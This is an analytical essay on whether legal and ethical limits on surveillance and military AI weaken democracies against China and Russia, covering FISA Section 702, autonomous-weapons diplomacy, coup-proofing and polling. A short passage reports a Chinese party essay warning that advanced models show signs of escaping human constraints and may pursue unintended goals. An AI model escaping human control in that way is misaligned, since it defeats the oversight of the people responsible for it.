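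The FBI made about 50,000 fewer searches in 2025 than in 2023. If one search in 10,000 had exposed a serious threat, and the abandoned searches were as useful as the rest, the FBI would have missed about five threats. If the rules mostly deterred careless searches, it may have missed none. The Justice Department could learn more by having auditors run a sample of the searches that agents considered but didn't make.

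There is better evidence that some searches for Americans are useful. The board reports that in 2023 the FBI stopped a possibly imminent attack by an American who had researched specific infrastructure sites. The FBI had first identified him less than a month earlier, and searches of Section 702 data helped agents follow him as he moved between messaging platforms. The searches predated the 2024 act, but the act would not have prevented them, because the FBI had good reason to make them.

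Section 702 also helps the FBI counter autocracies. The FBI used it to detect Chinese attempts to hack an American transport hub and to warn a former senior official whom Iranian hackers had researched. In the second half of fiscal 2025, it contributed to 53% of the FBI's technical reporting on China and 77% of its reporting on Russia.

This value comes mostly from collecting foreigners' messages, which the new search rules did not restrict. The number of foreign targets rose from 268,590 in 2023 to 349,823 in 2025. NSA information from Section 702 appeared in 59% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2024 and 63% in 2025. These percentages don't measure how much the information mattered, but they give no sign that protecting Americans weakened intelligence on foreign states.

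The 2026 review deserves some caution. The board normally has five members and needs three to conduct oversight business, but its staff published the report without a quorum vote, when the board had only one member. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) points out that concern about too few searches was unusual for a body that had historically focused on misuse. The Inspector General reviewed only one year under the new act and declined to conclude that the FBI's problems were over.

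### What Congress decided in 2026

Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026. The House had passed a three-year renewal in April by 235 votes to 191 (Peller and Pecorin, 2026, *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate*), but the bill stalled in the Senate. Congress then approved a six-week extension (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*). The House rejected another extension on 11 June.

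Members of the majority had different reasons. According to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026), a group of Republicans refused to renew the power without a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' data. Most Democrats objected to Bill Pulte, Trump's temporary choice to lead the intelligence agencies. Both groups distrusted the people who would use the power. Weak limits may therefore have helped cause the government to lose the power, which complicates the objection.

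Collection under Section 702 has continued despite the lapse. In March 2026 the surveillance court approved the programme for a year, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders remain valid until they expire. The Brennan Center calculates that they will expire on 17 March 2027. Nobody has tested this arrangement in court since the lapse.

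Congress had not restored the law by 4 December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Three senior officials had asked it to in November. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to put the renewal into the annual defence bill. Baratta thinks the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that two leading Democrats on intelligence, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, want to renew the law before that majority takes office.

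If Congress does nothing, the argument that limits handicap democracies will become much stronger in March. The government would then generally need a court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. If each application took a lawyer only ten hours, covering the targets of 2025 would take about 3.5 million hours, or a year's work for about 1,750 lawyers. Many targets would not meet the standard. Agencies could replace some of the lost surveillance in other ways, and two Senate committee chairs have suggested an executive order to fill the gap.

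The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) quotes a warning from the Joint Chiefs of Staff that losing Section 702 would "increase risk to the Joint Force". The document is advocacy, but the warning is plausible if the whole programme ended. It is a poor argument against a warrant requirement, which would not restrict the collection of foreigners' messages.

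A warrant requirement would still hinder some investigations, because agents often search at the start of an inquiry, before they have the evidence a judge would want. In 2025 at least 3,934 of the FBI's search terms belonged to people or companies it was already investigating, so a judge might have approved some of those searches. At least 786 terms were used in searches meant to protect the American concerned, for example from hackers, and an exception for people who consent could cover many of these.

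### What AI changes

The search rules rely on reading being slow. The FBI defines a search as using one or more terms to retrieve data, so an analyst who reads through a file has not made a search. The Justice Department told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that some FBI staff may already be reviewing the data by hand instead of searching it. At 250 words a minute, one person working full-time would need more than six years to read a million messages of 200 words each. A language model could read them in hours and list every American who criticised the president.

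It is unclear whether the rules would treat that as a search for an American, because nobody would have typed in a name. The argument over the filtering tool involved a similar question. Unless Congress or the court updates the definition, AI could remove most of the protection the rules provide, even though they would formally remain in force.

AI could also make limits easier to follow. The FBI's internal auditors developed a Query Assistant, which rates the risk that a planned search breaks the rules and explains the rating. Its developers were exploring machine learning to help agents write justifications. Some witnesses told the Inspector General that the tool might further discourage agents from running searches. But if it works well, it could reduce the paperwork and the fear of mistakes that seem to have deterred useful searches.

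The legal gap is wider for data the government buys. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's phone location history from a phone company. Agencies have reasoned that they may buy similar data from brokers without a warrant because anyone else can buy it. A panel advising the Director of National Intelligence warned in a report released in 2023 that such data now reveals sensitive details about almost everyone. The House voted in 2024 to require a court order for these purchases, but the bill did not become law.

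This gap worried Anthropic when it refused to support domestic surveillance, because a model can link a phone's movements to purchases, posts and public records. In November 2026, more than 25 civil society groups asked Congress to close it.

If Congress barred only American agencies from buying data from brokers, it could help China, because foreign spies could still get the data and counterintelligence officers would lose a tool for finding them. In 2023, researchers at Duke University bought records on American military personnel from brokers for as little as 12 cents each, some of them through a website with an Asian domain. A limit on what brokers may collect and sell would restrict both sides, and would probably make the United States safer from a foreign rival.

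A government that collects less data also has less that can be stolen. The FBI said in November 2024 that Chinese hackers had broken into American phone companies and copied some information that the companies had gathered for law enforcement under court orders.

### Do surveillance states build better AI?

The best evidence that limits on AI use might handicap democracies against autocracies comes from *AI-tocracy*, a 2023 study by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They examined face recognition in China, using records of almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and more than 9,000 episodes of unrest.

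The economists first asked whether unrest leads local governments to buy face recognition. They used differences in the weather because governments that buy more cameras may also differ in many other ways. Weather affects whether people protest but has little direct effect on police budgets. Purchases of face recognition rose in the quarter after unrest. In places that had bought more of it, weather that would normally bring people onto the streets led to less unrest.

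Companies that won the contracts produced about 49% more software products in the two years after their first contract than before it. They produced more for both commercial customers and the government, and they became more likely to export. Rivals without contracts did not measurably suffer.

A contract brings money and prestige as well as data, so this result alone does not show that surveillance data caused the gain. A related study by Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman compared contracts with police forces that had many cameras to contracts with forces that had few. Companies with the data-rich contracts later developed more commercial software, so access to the state's data seems to help in face recognition.

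Both studies compare Chinese companies with one another and count products without measuring their quality, so neither shows that China gains an advantage over democracies. A company in a democracy might get similar help from public funding or from data people have agreed to share.

The gain probably carries over only weakly to military AI. Face recognition could help an army run checkpoints or control an occupied city. But a drone that steers itself towards a truck needs pictures of military vehicles taken from the air, often through smoke or camouflage, and street cameras in Chinese cities do not supply these. Ukraine has gathered such pictures by fighting.

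The link to general AI is weaker still. Language models learn mainly from text, computer code, and practice on tasks whose answers a computer can check, so millions of hours of surveillance footage add little. Private messages would be more useful, but neither study tested whether Chinese developers train on them or benefit from doing so.

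## How party control, coup fears and bad information affect autocracies' use of AI

The objection's third claim is that rival autocracies face no comparable limits. China and Russia have both taken official positions on military AI, though it is unclear whether these forbid anything their armies want. A ruler's fear of a coup, or his officials' fear of him, can also restrict an army without any written rule. Most of the good evidence on this informal restraint comes from armies that fought before modern AI existed.

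### What China says about human control

On 11 March 2026, a reporter asked Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of AI. Jiang warned against "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death" and said that the disaster in the film *The Terminator* could come true. In the English text of the ministry's statement, he added that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control".

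The Chinese text has no such clause. In Chinese, Jiang said only that people should keep the leading role in military uses of AI, which is much vaguer, so foreign readers got a firmer promise than Chinese officers did. Even in English, Jiang did not explain what counts as control, and he was criticising the United States rather than announcing a rule for the PLA.

In November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay signed Qing Yuan, which warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It says that in an "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself, AI could develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the warning on 27 November. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie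 Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

The essay also warns that faster command systems leave less time for decisions and that an algorithm's mistake could easily escalate a conflict. It calls for red lines and for AI to remain under human control at all times, but it doesn't name any weapon that the PLA should give up. It recommends that countries begin with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health, and proposes long-term dialogue on autonomous weapons.

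The party has a selfish reason to mean part of this, because an AI system that escapes human control also escapes the party's control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the risks that worry researchers at Anthropic. This fear could lead China to restrain systems that might act against their owners, but it gives China no reason to restrain drones that reliably hit the targets their pilots choose.

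### The narrow class of weapons China would ban

China has supported a binding agreement on autonomous weapons for years, but it wants a very narrow one. According to *China's position on autonomous weapons*, it was already proposing its current definition in 2018. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which it submitted to United Nations talks, describes the weapons it finds unacceptable:

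- They carry enough explosive or other means to kill.
- No person intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill regardless of conditions and targets.
- They learn on their own and gain abilities beyond what people expected.

China proposed a ban on weapons with "all of the five characteristics", and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, which covers the talks for campaigners, also treats them "as a package". A drone that searches for people and kills them without further orders has the first two, but it falls outside China's ban if its operator can recall it or if its software stays the same in the field.

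China could sign this ban and give up almost nothing, because a weapon with all five features would be of little use to the PLA. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, and few commanders would want a weapon that changes its own behaviour and cannot be stopped.

China's conditions for "acceptable" weapons look stricter. Such weapons can be highly autonomous, but people must be able to suspend them "at any time". Read literally, this condition would rule out a drone that continues its attack after jamming cuts the link. But China would let each state choose its own measures for weapons in this category, so the condition commits the PLA to very little. A drone that nobody can recall, but whose software does not evolve, fits neither category.

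Chinese diplomats have also avoided saying when they would accept a treaty. In October 2025 they supported one "when conditions are ripe", and in December China abstained on a General Assembly resolution about autonomous weapons. In its *Working paper* (2025), China asked for a balance between "legitimate military security needs and humanitarian concerns" and for decisions by consensus.

### Russia's objection to new rules

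Russia is more direct. Like the United States, it argues that existing law is enough and opposes any new binding agreement, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. *No New Rules Needed*, published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, describes how Russia set out its national approach in March 2024 and later argued that moving the talks to another forum would be "counterproductive". The current forum works by consensus, so Russia can block any proposal there.

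Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that in November 2026 Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the conference's final text and objected to "prohibitions and restrictions". Løvold's organisation wants a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives a similar account, reporting that advocacy groups mainly blamed Russia for the obstruction.

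Russia therefore fits the objection's description of a rival that accepts no new limit, but autocracies as a group do not. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a report in the Guardian, lists China and Iran among the countries that said they supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea preferred a nonbinding agreement. In its public statements, China was more open to a treaty than several democracies, though it risked little by saying so while Russia and the United States were blocking one.

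### Who could enforce a Chinese promise?

The Pentagon also writes and waives its own rules on autonomous weapons, but it has to notify Congress of its waivers, American reporters publish leaks, and Anthropic could take the department to court. China has no independent legislature, press or courts, so if the PLA fielded a weapon that contradicted the defence ministry's principles, no Chinese institution outside the party could expose or stop it.

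Chinese companies are in no position to refuse either. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* quotes a Taiwanese forum user who asked whether Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, would dare tell the PLA what it could use his models for. Many Chinese commentators said companies have no right to set such limits. Those quoted in Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* (2026) argued that a company may choose whether to join a defence programme but cannot dictate how an army uses AI. American officials have long warned that Chinese companies cannot even choose whether to take part, because Chinese law can compel them to help the intelligence services.

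The party can, however, enforce a limit on the army whenever its leaders want one, because a Chinese general who defies them risks prison. Limits that protect the leaders themselves, such as a rule that no machine may launch a nuclear weapon without their order, are therefore credible. Limits that protect foreign civilians or Chinese dissidents last only as long as the leaders find them convenient.

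Some questions may still be open inside the party. ChinaTalk points to a February 2025 article in the People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, in which the scholar Zhu Qichao asked whether an autonomous weapon or its operators should bear the blame for its mistakes. Zhu did not settle the question, and the editors would probably not have printed it if the leadership had already decided on the answer.

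### How fear of a coup weakens an army

An army strong enough to defend a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge argues that rulers who fear their own officers more than a foreign enemy organise their armies to make a coup difficult, and that the same arrangements make those armies bad at fighting. She looks at four areas:

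| | Army organised to fight | Army organised to prevent a coup |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Officers rise through skill | Officers rise through loyalty or family ties |
| Training | Large units train often and realistically | Training is rare, since a big exercise could hide a coup |
| Command | Officers at the front can make decisions | Decisions come from the top, through rival chains of command |
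| Information | Units share what they know | Units report only upwards, and intelligence officers watch their own side |

Poverty or culture could also explain why an army fights badly, so Talmadge compared similar states. North and South Vietnam shared much of their culture and were about equally developed, and the South had lavish American equipment. But South Vietnam's leaders faced repeated coup plots and chose many commanders for loyalty, and most of their units fought poorly. North Vietnam's leaders had little reason to fear a coup, and their army learned to carry out complex operations. South Vietnam's 1st Division followed better practices than the rest of its army and fought well, which national culture cannot explain.

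Her other pair is Iran and Iraq, which fought each other from 1980 to 1988. Saddam Hussein's heavily coup-proofed army did badly at first despite its modern weapons. After serious defeats in 1986, he gave some commanders more freedom and let selected units train together for large attacks. Those units won a series of battles in 1988. Iran's new rulers had purged the officers they inherited from the Shah, and their forces struggled to coordinate infantry, tanks and artillery.

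Four countries are a small sample, but Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt found the same tendency in a 2011 statistical study of wars between states from 1967 to 1999. The more a state had coup-proofed its army, the worse the army tended to do in battle. These wars all came before modern AI.

North Vietnam, like China today, was a one-party dictatorship with political officers throughout its army, yet it fought very well, which counts against expecting the PLA to fail. In Talmadge's account, the damage comes from the ruler's fear of a coup, and some autocrats fear coups much less than others. Saddam's recovery also shows that a ruler can loosen his control of the army when the foreign threat grows. But he took six years to do it, and a war over Taiwan might be shorter.

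If the mechanism carries over to AI, it should affect some systems far more than others. A ruler who stops his commanders from sharing information would find a system like Maven hard to build, or would let only his own headquarters see all the information. A drone with terminal guidance doesn't need that sharing and gives no general the means to seize the capital. Russia's rapid work on guided drones is consistent with this, though nobody has yet compared how coup-proofed and other armies use AI.

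### Bad information and the invasion of Ukraine

In the 1990s, the economist Ronald Wintrobe described a *dictator's dilemma*, in which the more people fear a ruler, the less they tell him about what they really think. The same fear distorts official reports. If a report passes through five levels of officials and each leaves out a fifth of the bad news it receives, only about a third of the bad news reaches the top.

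Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is the best-known recent case. The Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's main domestic security agency, also handled intelligence on Ukraine. In August 2022, the Washington Post reported that the FSB's own polls had shown that large parts of the Ukrainian population were ready to resist. FSB officers nevertheless told the Kremlin that Ukrainians would welcome Russian troops. Researchers at RUSI, a defence institute in London, later found that Russia had planned to complete the invasion in ten days and had told many of its units about it only hours before it began.

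Putin's officials had reason to be careful about what they told him. Three days before the invasion, he humiliated Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, on national television for stumbling over an answer. In March 2022 the White House said that Putin's advisers were too afraid to tell him the truth about how the war was going. The American government had an interest in saying this and published no evidence for it, but the claim fits what the Post found.

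Fear of Putin explains only part of the mistake, since American officials also expected Kyiv to fall within days. Secrecy also did damage, because officers who don't know about a plan can't point out that it lacks fuel or reserves. Democratic leaders receive distorted intelligence too, as the American and British claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003 showed, but official inquiries in both countries later published what had gone wrong.

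If the Post is right, the FSB had the polls and officers who could interpret them, so the Russian failure had little to do with a lack of data or computing power. An AI system could have drawn the right conclusion from the same polls, but someone would still have had to report it to Putin.

### Purges at the top of the PLA

Xi Jinping leads the Chinese Communist Party and chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. He has removed an unusually large number of his generals. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, one of the commission's two vice-chairmen. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of the other vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, and of Liu Zhenli, who ran the joint staff. That left Xi and one other man on a commission that had seven members when its term began in 2022.

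Officially, many of these cases concern corruption. Stokes (2024), in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, told an American congressional commission that corruption had reportedly affected parts of China's nuclear missile forces and could also spoil its plans for AI. But the army's newspaper accused Zhang and Liu of undermining the system that gives Xi final authority over the military. If loyalty was the real issue, the purges resemble the promotions in Talmadge's weaker armies.

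There is some evidence that corruption cases have disrupted China's arms procurement in the short term. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found that the arms revenues of China's largest weapons companies fell by 10% in 2024, while those of the world's hundred largest rose by about 6%. Its researchers attributed the fall to corruption cases that delayed or cancelled major contracts. The figures cover all weapons, so we can't tell how much the delays affected AI.

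In the longer run, the purges could strengthen the PLA if they remove officers who bought their posts or took bribes for faulty equipment. The Pentagon's 2025 report on China's military allowed for both outcomes. The PLA should improve if the surviving officers have learned to expect punishment for theft, but if they expect it for disagreeing with Xi or reporting a failed test, its AI systems could be worse than official reports suggest.

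### What Chinese officers doubt and what the army buys

The PLA's official goal is "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI connects sensors, commanders and weapons. Stokes explains that Chinese planners want to attack the systems American forces rely on to work together, such as satellites, communications and supply systems, and that they would need AI to find those weak points quickly enough.

Chinese experts have published many doubts about reaching this goal. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reviews dozens of Chinese journal articles. The experts worried that the PLA lacks good combat data, that an enemy could disrupt its networks and sensors, and that commanders can't trust systems whose reasoning they can't follow. American officers share these worries, so autocracy does not cause most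 of them. The PLA is short of combat data because China has not fought a major war since 1979.

According to Stokes, PLA commanders may hesitate to trust an opaque model because they fear losing control of what it does. The South China Morning Post reported in 2024 that researchers at a PLA college had built an AI commander for simulated wars but kept it in the laboratory, because the Chinese Communist Party does not let a machine command its army. The party can enforce this limit without a court, but the limit applies to high command, where few democracies want AI in charge either.

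Procurement records are a better guide than doctrine to what the PLA is trying to field. Stokes cites a CSET study of 343 AI-related equipment contracts, which fell into seven areas:

- intelligent and autonomous vehicles
- intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance
- maintenance and logistics
- information and electronic warfare
- simulation and training
- command and control
- automatic target recognition

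The list looks much like an American one, with no major category missing that would suggest the party has barred it. A later CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), examined 2,857 contract awards from 2023 and 2024 and found 1,560 different winners, so the PLA evidently has plenty of AI suppliers. Most repeat winners were not large state-owned defence companies.

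A contract shows only that the army wanted something, and the most sensitive purchases are probably secret. When Stokes testified in February 2024, no Chinese weapon appeared to have a meaningful level of AI-enabled autonomy. China has since paraded uncrewed aircraft, vehicles and submarines through Beijing, but a parade doesn't show how much they can do without human control.

The PLA's organisation may hinder its use of AI more than any rule does. Stokes testified that one branch, the Strategic Support Force, controlled most of the army's AI development and might not want to share it, while other branches might not want to depend on it. Two months after the testimony, Xi abolished the branch and split its work among three new forces. The change could bring AI closer to the units that need it, or it could create three rival forces where there had been one.

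### What censorship costs Chinese models

Chinese law requires AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". Under technical guidance from February 2024, developers should test their models on sensitive questions. A model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it is meant to refuse and no more than 5% of those it is meant to answer. AI companies in democracies face no comparable requirement, so China's limits are stricter in this respect.

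CrowdStrike, an American security company, measured one side effect in November 2025 by asking the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to write software and checking the results for security flaws. With neutral requests, 19% of the programs had serious flaws. The share rose to 27% when CrowdStrike said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The model also refused 45% of requests to write software for Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans.

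CrowdStrike's explanation is that political training had spilled over into coding, but this is a guess because the company could not see how DeepSeek had trained the model. The effect also appeared only with certain sensitive words, which an engineer could leave out.

Other evidence suggests that censorship does little harm to general ability. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, retrained R1 to answer questions on about 300 censored topics. The model's scores in mathematics and reasoning stayed about the same. If censorship had badly damaged those skills, the scores might have risen, although retraining can't restore everything a model failed to learn originally.

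The PLA can avoid most of the harm from political filters by using models without them, since the Chinese rules cover services for the public. The remaining danger, narrower but possibly more serious, is that a model that has learned to repeat the party's position on Taiwan would give poor advice on whether the Taiwanese would resist an invasion. Russia got a similar question wrong about Ukraine in 2022. No published test has measured how learning the party's position affects a model's advice.

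### Could AI free a dictator from his officers and informants?

AI may soon solve the problem that the evidence so far describes. A ruler promotes loyal but incompetent officers because he needs people to command his troops and cannot be sure that able officers will be loyal. If machines took over more of the command, he could have both loyalty and skill. The PLA's leaders have long complained that some officers cannot judge a situation, understand their orders or make decisions, which are among the failings that Chinese writers call the "five incapables". Software that helped these officers plan would be more useful to the PLA than to an army with better officers. Stokes accepts that Chinese leaders might trust programmable machines more than people.

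AI could also help a ruler check what his officials tell him. He could compare a general's report with satellite images, fuel records and the general's own messages. With enough monitoring, plotting would become so dangerous that he could let his officers train together and talk to each other. He would then need less coup-proofing, so it would do less damage.

The best evidence for this comes from air pollution. Chinese cities used to measure their own air, and local officials had an interest in low readings. Then the central government installed monitors that sent data to Beijing automatically. Michael Greenstone and colleagues compared the readings just before and just after each city's change and found that reported levels of one major pollutant immediately rose by 35%. Automation had stopped local officials from altering the numbers, so Beijing could now see pollution they had hidden.

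These air-quality monitors used no AI and measured something simple. Officials also found ways around them. In the city of Xi'an, some stuffed cotton into the air intakes and were later convicted. An officer whose career depends on a readiness score has a similar reason to feed false data into the system that calculates it.

Officials' resistance also hindered a Chinese project that did use AI. The South China Morning Post reported in 2019 that a system called Zero Trust had compared officials' bank, property and family records to detect corruption, and had caught 8,721 officials. Only about 1% of counties and cities had used it, and several had switched it off because officials disliked it. Xi could order them to turn it back on, but a ruler who needs thousands of officials to run the country can't easily punish everyone the system catches.

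Political scientists disagree about what happens when autocracies use AI to gauge public opinion. In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that AI could make a dictator's information worse. They reason that people who live in fear hide their opinions, so models trained on what they say in public produce a false picture, which the ruler trusts because it came from a machine.

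Eddie Yang tested part of this argument in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, using an experiment and data on Chinese censorship. The more past censorship and repression there was, the less accurately AI identified what the government would want to censor. Accuracy fell further in a crisis, when people began to say what they really thought. More data of the same kind did not easily fix the problem, but data from freer societies helped.

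Yang studied censorship of the public, so the result applies only indirectly to armies. It suggests that AI helps a dictator most with facts that are hard to fake, such as a ship's position, and least with facts that people have a reason to hide, such as whether a regiment would obey an order to fire on a crowd. A coup depends on the second kind of fact. If AI replaced the regiment altogether, the ruler would no longer need to know whether soldiers would obey, but he would then depend on the few engineers who controlled the AI.

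### Directing companies and accepting risk

The rest of the counter-argument does not depend on advances in technology. Pei-Shiue Hsieh, an analyst at a Taiwanese defence institute quoted by ChinaTalk, thinks non-democracies have an "asymmetric advantage" in military AI because ethical campaigns can influence only democratic governments and companies. Hsieh compares this to a missile treaty that restricted the United States while China, which never joined, built up the same class of missiles. Hsieh also asks whether the world would be safer if Anthropic's refusal had spread through Silicon Valley and only China had armed itself with AI.

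China's power to direct its companies would matter a great deal if no American company were willing to do what Anthropic refused to do. So far it has mattered less, because other American companies were willing. China's policy of military-civil fusion, which channels civilian technology to the army, also has gaps. Stokes calls its scope "ambiguous" in practice, and China cannot obtain the advanced chips that American export controls withhold just by ordering its companies to help.

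Autocracies can also accept more risk. A ruler who does not face voters can field an unreliable weapon early, lose soldiers or kill civilians because of its mistakes, and carry on. Chinese researchers are willing to experiment. One team used DeepSeek to work through 10,000 battlefield situations in 48 seconds, which the team estimated would take human planners 48 hours. This comparison does not measure the quality of the plans.

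Early use brings an advantage only if the army learns from its failures. On the front in Ukraine, everyone can see when a guided drone misses a truck, and a Russian unit that hides the problem will soon run out of drones. Tolerating risk may well help Russia improve faster there. But a Chinese command system for a war over Taiwan can fail for years in ways that only a war would reveal, and any officers who do notice may be afraid to report it because the army's most senior generals have recently disappeared.

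## Whether restraint wins public support and allies

Some defenders of limits argue that restraint makes a democracy stronger, because citizens will back a government that accepts limits, engineers will work for it, and allies will trust it with their secrets. If they are right, the public should still support a limit after learning that a rival has none, and engineers and allies should be less willing to cooperate with a government that drops it.

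A broader version of this reply is that free countries fight better than dictatorships. Political scientists have tested this claim for decades with statistics on wars.

### Do democracies win more wars?

The belief that democracy is a disadvantage in war is much older than AI. *Democracy and Victory* (Desch, 2002) traces it from Thucydides to John F. Kennedy, who thought a democracy was "at a disadvantage" against a system built mainly for war.

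Reiter and Stam concluded the opposite in *Democracies at War* (2002), finding that democracies win about 80% of their wars. Democracies won 93% of the wars they started and 63% of the wars in which another state attacked them. Dictatorships won about 60% of the wars they started. The 93% comes from only about 15 wars, so two more defeats would have cut it to 80%.

Dan Reiter and Allan Stam gave two main explanations for why democracies win wars. Elected leaders tend to start only wars they can win, because they risk losing office if they lose and because open debate exposes bad plans. Soldiers from democracies also show more initiative and have better leaders, and enemy troops surrender to them more readily because they expect decent treatment. Reiter and Stam rejected the idea that democracies win because they or their allies are more powerful, so their study doesn't support the argument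 that limits help democracies win wars by attracting allies.

Michael Desch recalculated democracies' win rate in wars since 1815 in two ways. Excluding three draws, democracies won 23 of 28 wars (82%). When one side was more democratic than the other, the more democratic side won 36 of 51 wars (71%). The stronger side won about as often in wars between states from 1800 to 1998, so military power predicts victory roughly as well as democracy does.

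Desch argues that many of the 23 victories are poor evidence. For example, the count treats the Second World War as one democratic victory, but in 1940 Germany defeated Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands, although it had fewer troops and made less steel than they did combined. The later victory in Europe depended heavily on the Soviet Union. If we count the fall of France as a defeat, leave out the later war in Europe and keep the victory over Japan, the democracies' record becomes 23 of 29, or 79%. This correction changes little by itself, so Desch's case depends on discounting many other wars.

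In some of those wars, the democracy was far stronger than its enemy. Excluding them is debatable, because Reiter and Stam would expect such wars if elected leaders are good at choosing weak opponents.

Downes (2009) made a more damaging criticism in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?*, finding that the democratic advantage was no longer statistically significant once draws counted as an outcome. He also studied President Lyndon Johnson's decision to escalate the war in Vietnam. Johnson's senior officials expected a long and costly stalemate, but he went ahead partly because he feared that withdrawal would cause a domestic backlash and destroy his programme of social reforms.

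*Another Skirmish in the Battle over Democracies and War* (Reiter, Stam and Downes, 2009) continued a debate that political scientists still have not settled. *Democratic victory and war duration* (2025) reports that democracies appear less likely to win the longer a war lasts. This may be partly because easy victories come quickly, but the pattern is a warning for anyone who expects a long war with China.

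None of this work shows that democracies do worse in war overall. Even Desch, who is very sceptical that they have an advantage, concludes that they have no particular disadvantage. Past wars are therefore evidence against the old belief that democracy itself makes countries lose wars, but we cannot tell from them whether AI will change this.

### Why winning does not show that limits helped

Democracies differ from autocracies in many ways. They tend to be richer, and their armies are less often organized to prevent coups. To find out whether limits help, we would need to compare democracies under tight limits with similar democracies under loose ones, and none of these studies does that.

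Democracies have also dropped many of their limits during wars. In the Second World War, the United States censored the press and interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, so the limits it suspended can't explain its victory.

Reiter and Stam's explanations suggest that some limits could help. For example, a ban on spying on journalists and the opposition protects people who might talk a leader out of a bad war. This protection can fail, as it did when Johnson escalated the war in Vietnam despite already having the warnings he needed.

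Restraint can also help an army by encouraging its enemies to surrender. In the last weeks of the Second World War in Europe, many German soldiers moved west to surrender to American or British troops instead of Soviet ones. Each enemy who surrenders is one fewer to fight, so rules on the treatment of prisoners can save an army's own soldiers. An autonomous weapon that could not recognise a surrender would lose this advantage. This is a good military argument for limiting such weapons, but not for limiting, say, planning software.

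### Public support after a rival builds the weapons

When pollsters do not mention a rival, people mostly oppose autonomous weapons. The polling company Ipsos asked people in 28 countries about them in December 2020. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021), 62% were opposed and 21% in favour. Human Rights Watch co-founded the campaign that commissioned the poll.

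In an experiment published in 2016, Michael Horowitz tested how firm this opposition was among Americans. Without added context, 48% opposed autonomous weapons and 38% supported them. Support was higher among people who first read that the weapons were needed, for example to protect American troops. The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports his view that moral doubts fade once adversaries are developing and deploying the technology.

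Charli Carpenter, who had run an earlier survey on the subject, objected in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that Horowitz had given people reasons to support autonomous weapons but no reasons to fear them, such as civilian deaths. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), Horowitz replied that people form their opinions during political debates, in which leaders will make such arguments. He agreed that support would probably fall if people heard that the weapons worked badly.

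Horowitz's method is better for judging whether restraint would last, because democracies do face rivals who are developing these weapons. But a real war would also show people the weapons' mistakes, which is the information Carpenter wanted included.

Gallup measured the effect of a rival more directly. It surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, give the main results:

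| Should the United States develop AI-enabled autonomous weapons? | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of other countries | 39% | 48% |
| If other countries develop them first | 53% | 32% |

Opponents went from leading by 9 points to trailing by 21, and strong support roughly doubled, from 12% to 25%. Gallup conducted the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which campaigns for the United States to win the technology race with China. The question was also hypothetical, and real news about a rival's weapons could shift Americans' views more or less than it did.

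*AI on the Battlefield?* reports a later experiment, part of a study of 2,500 Americans. Support for lethal autonomous weapons rose among people who learned that rivals were already developing them. It also rose among people who learned that allies were developing them, which suggests that fear of an enemy is not the only reason. Some people may think a weapon is more acceptable if other countries have it.

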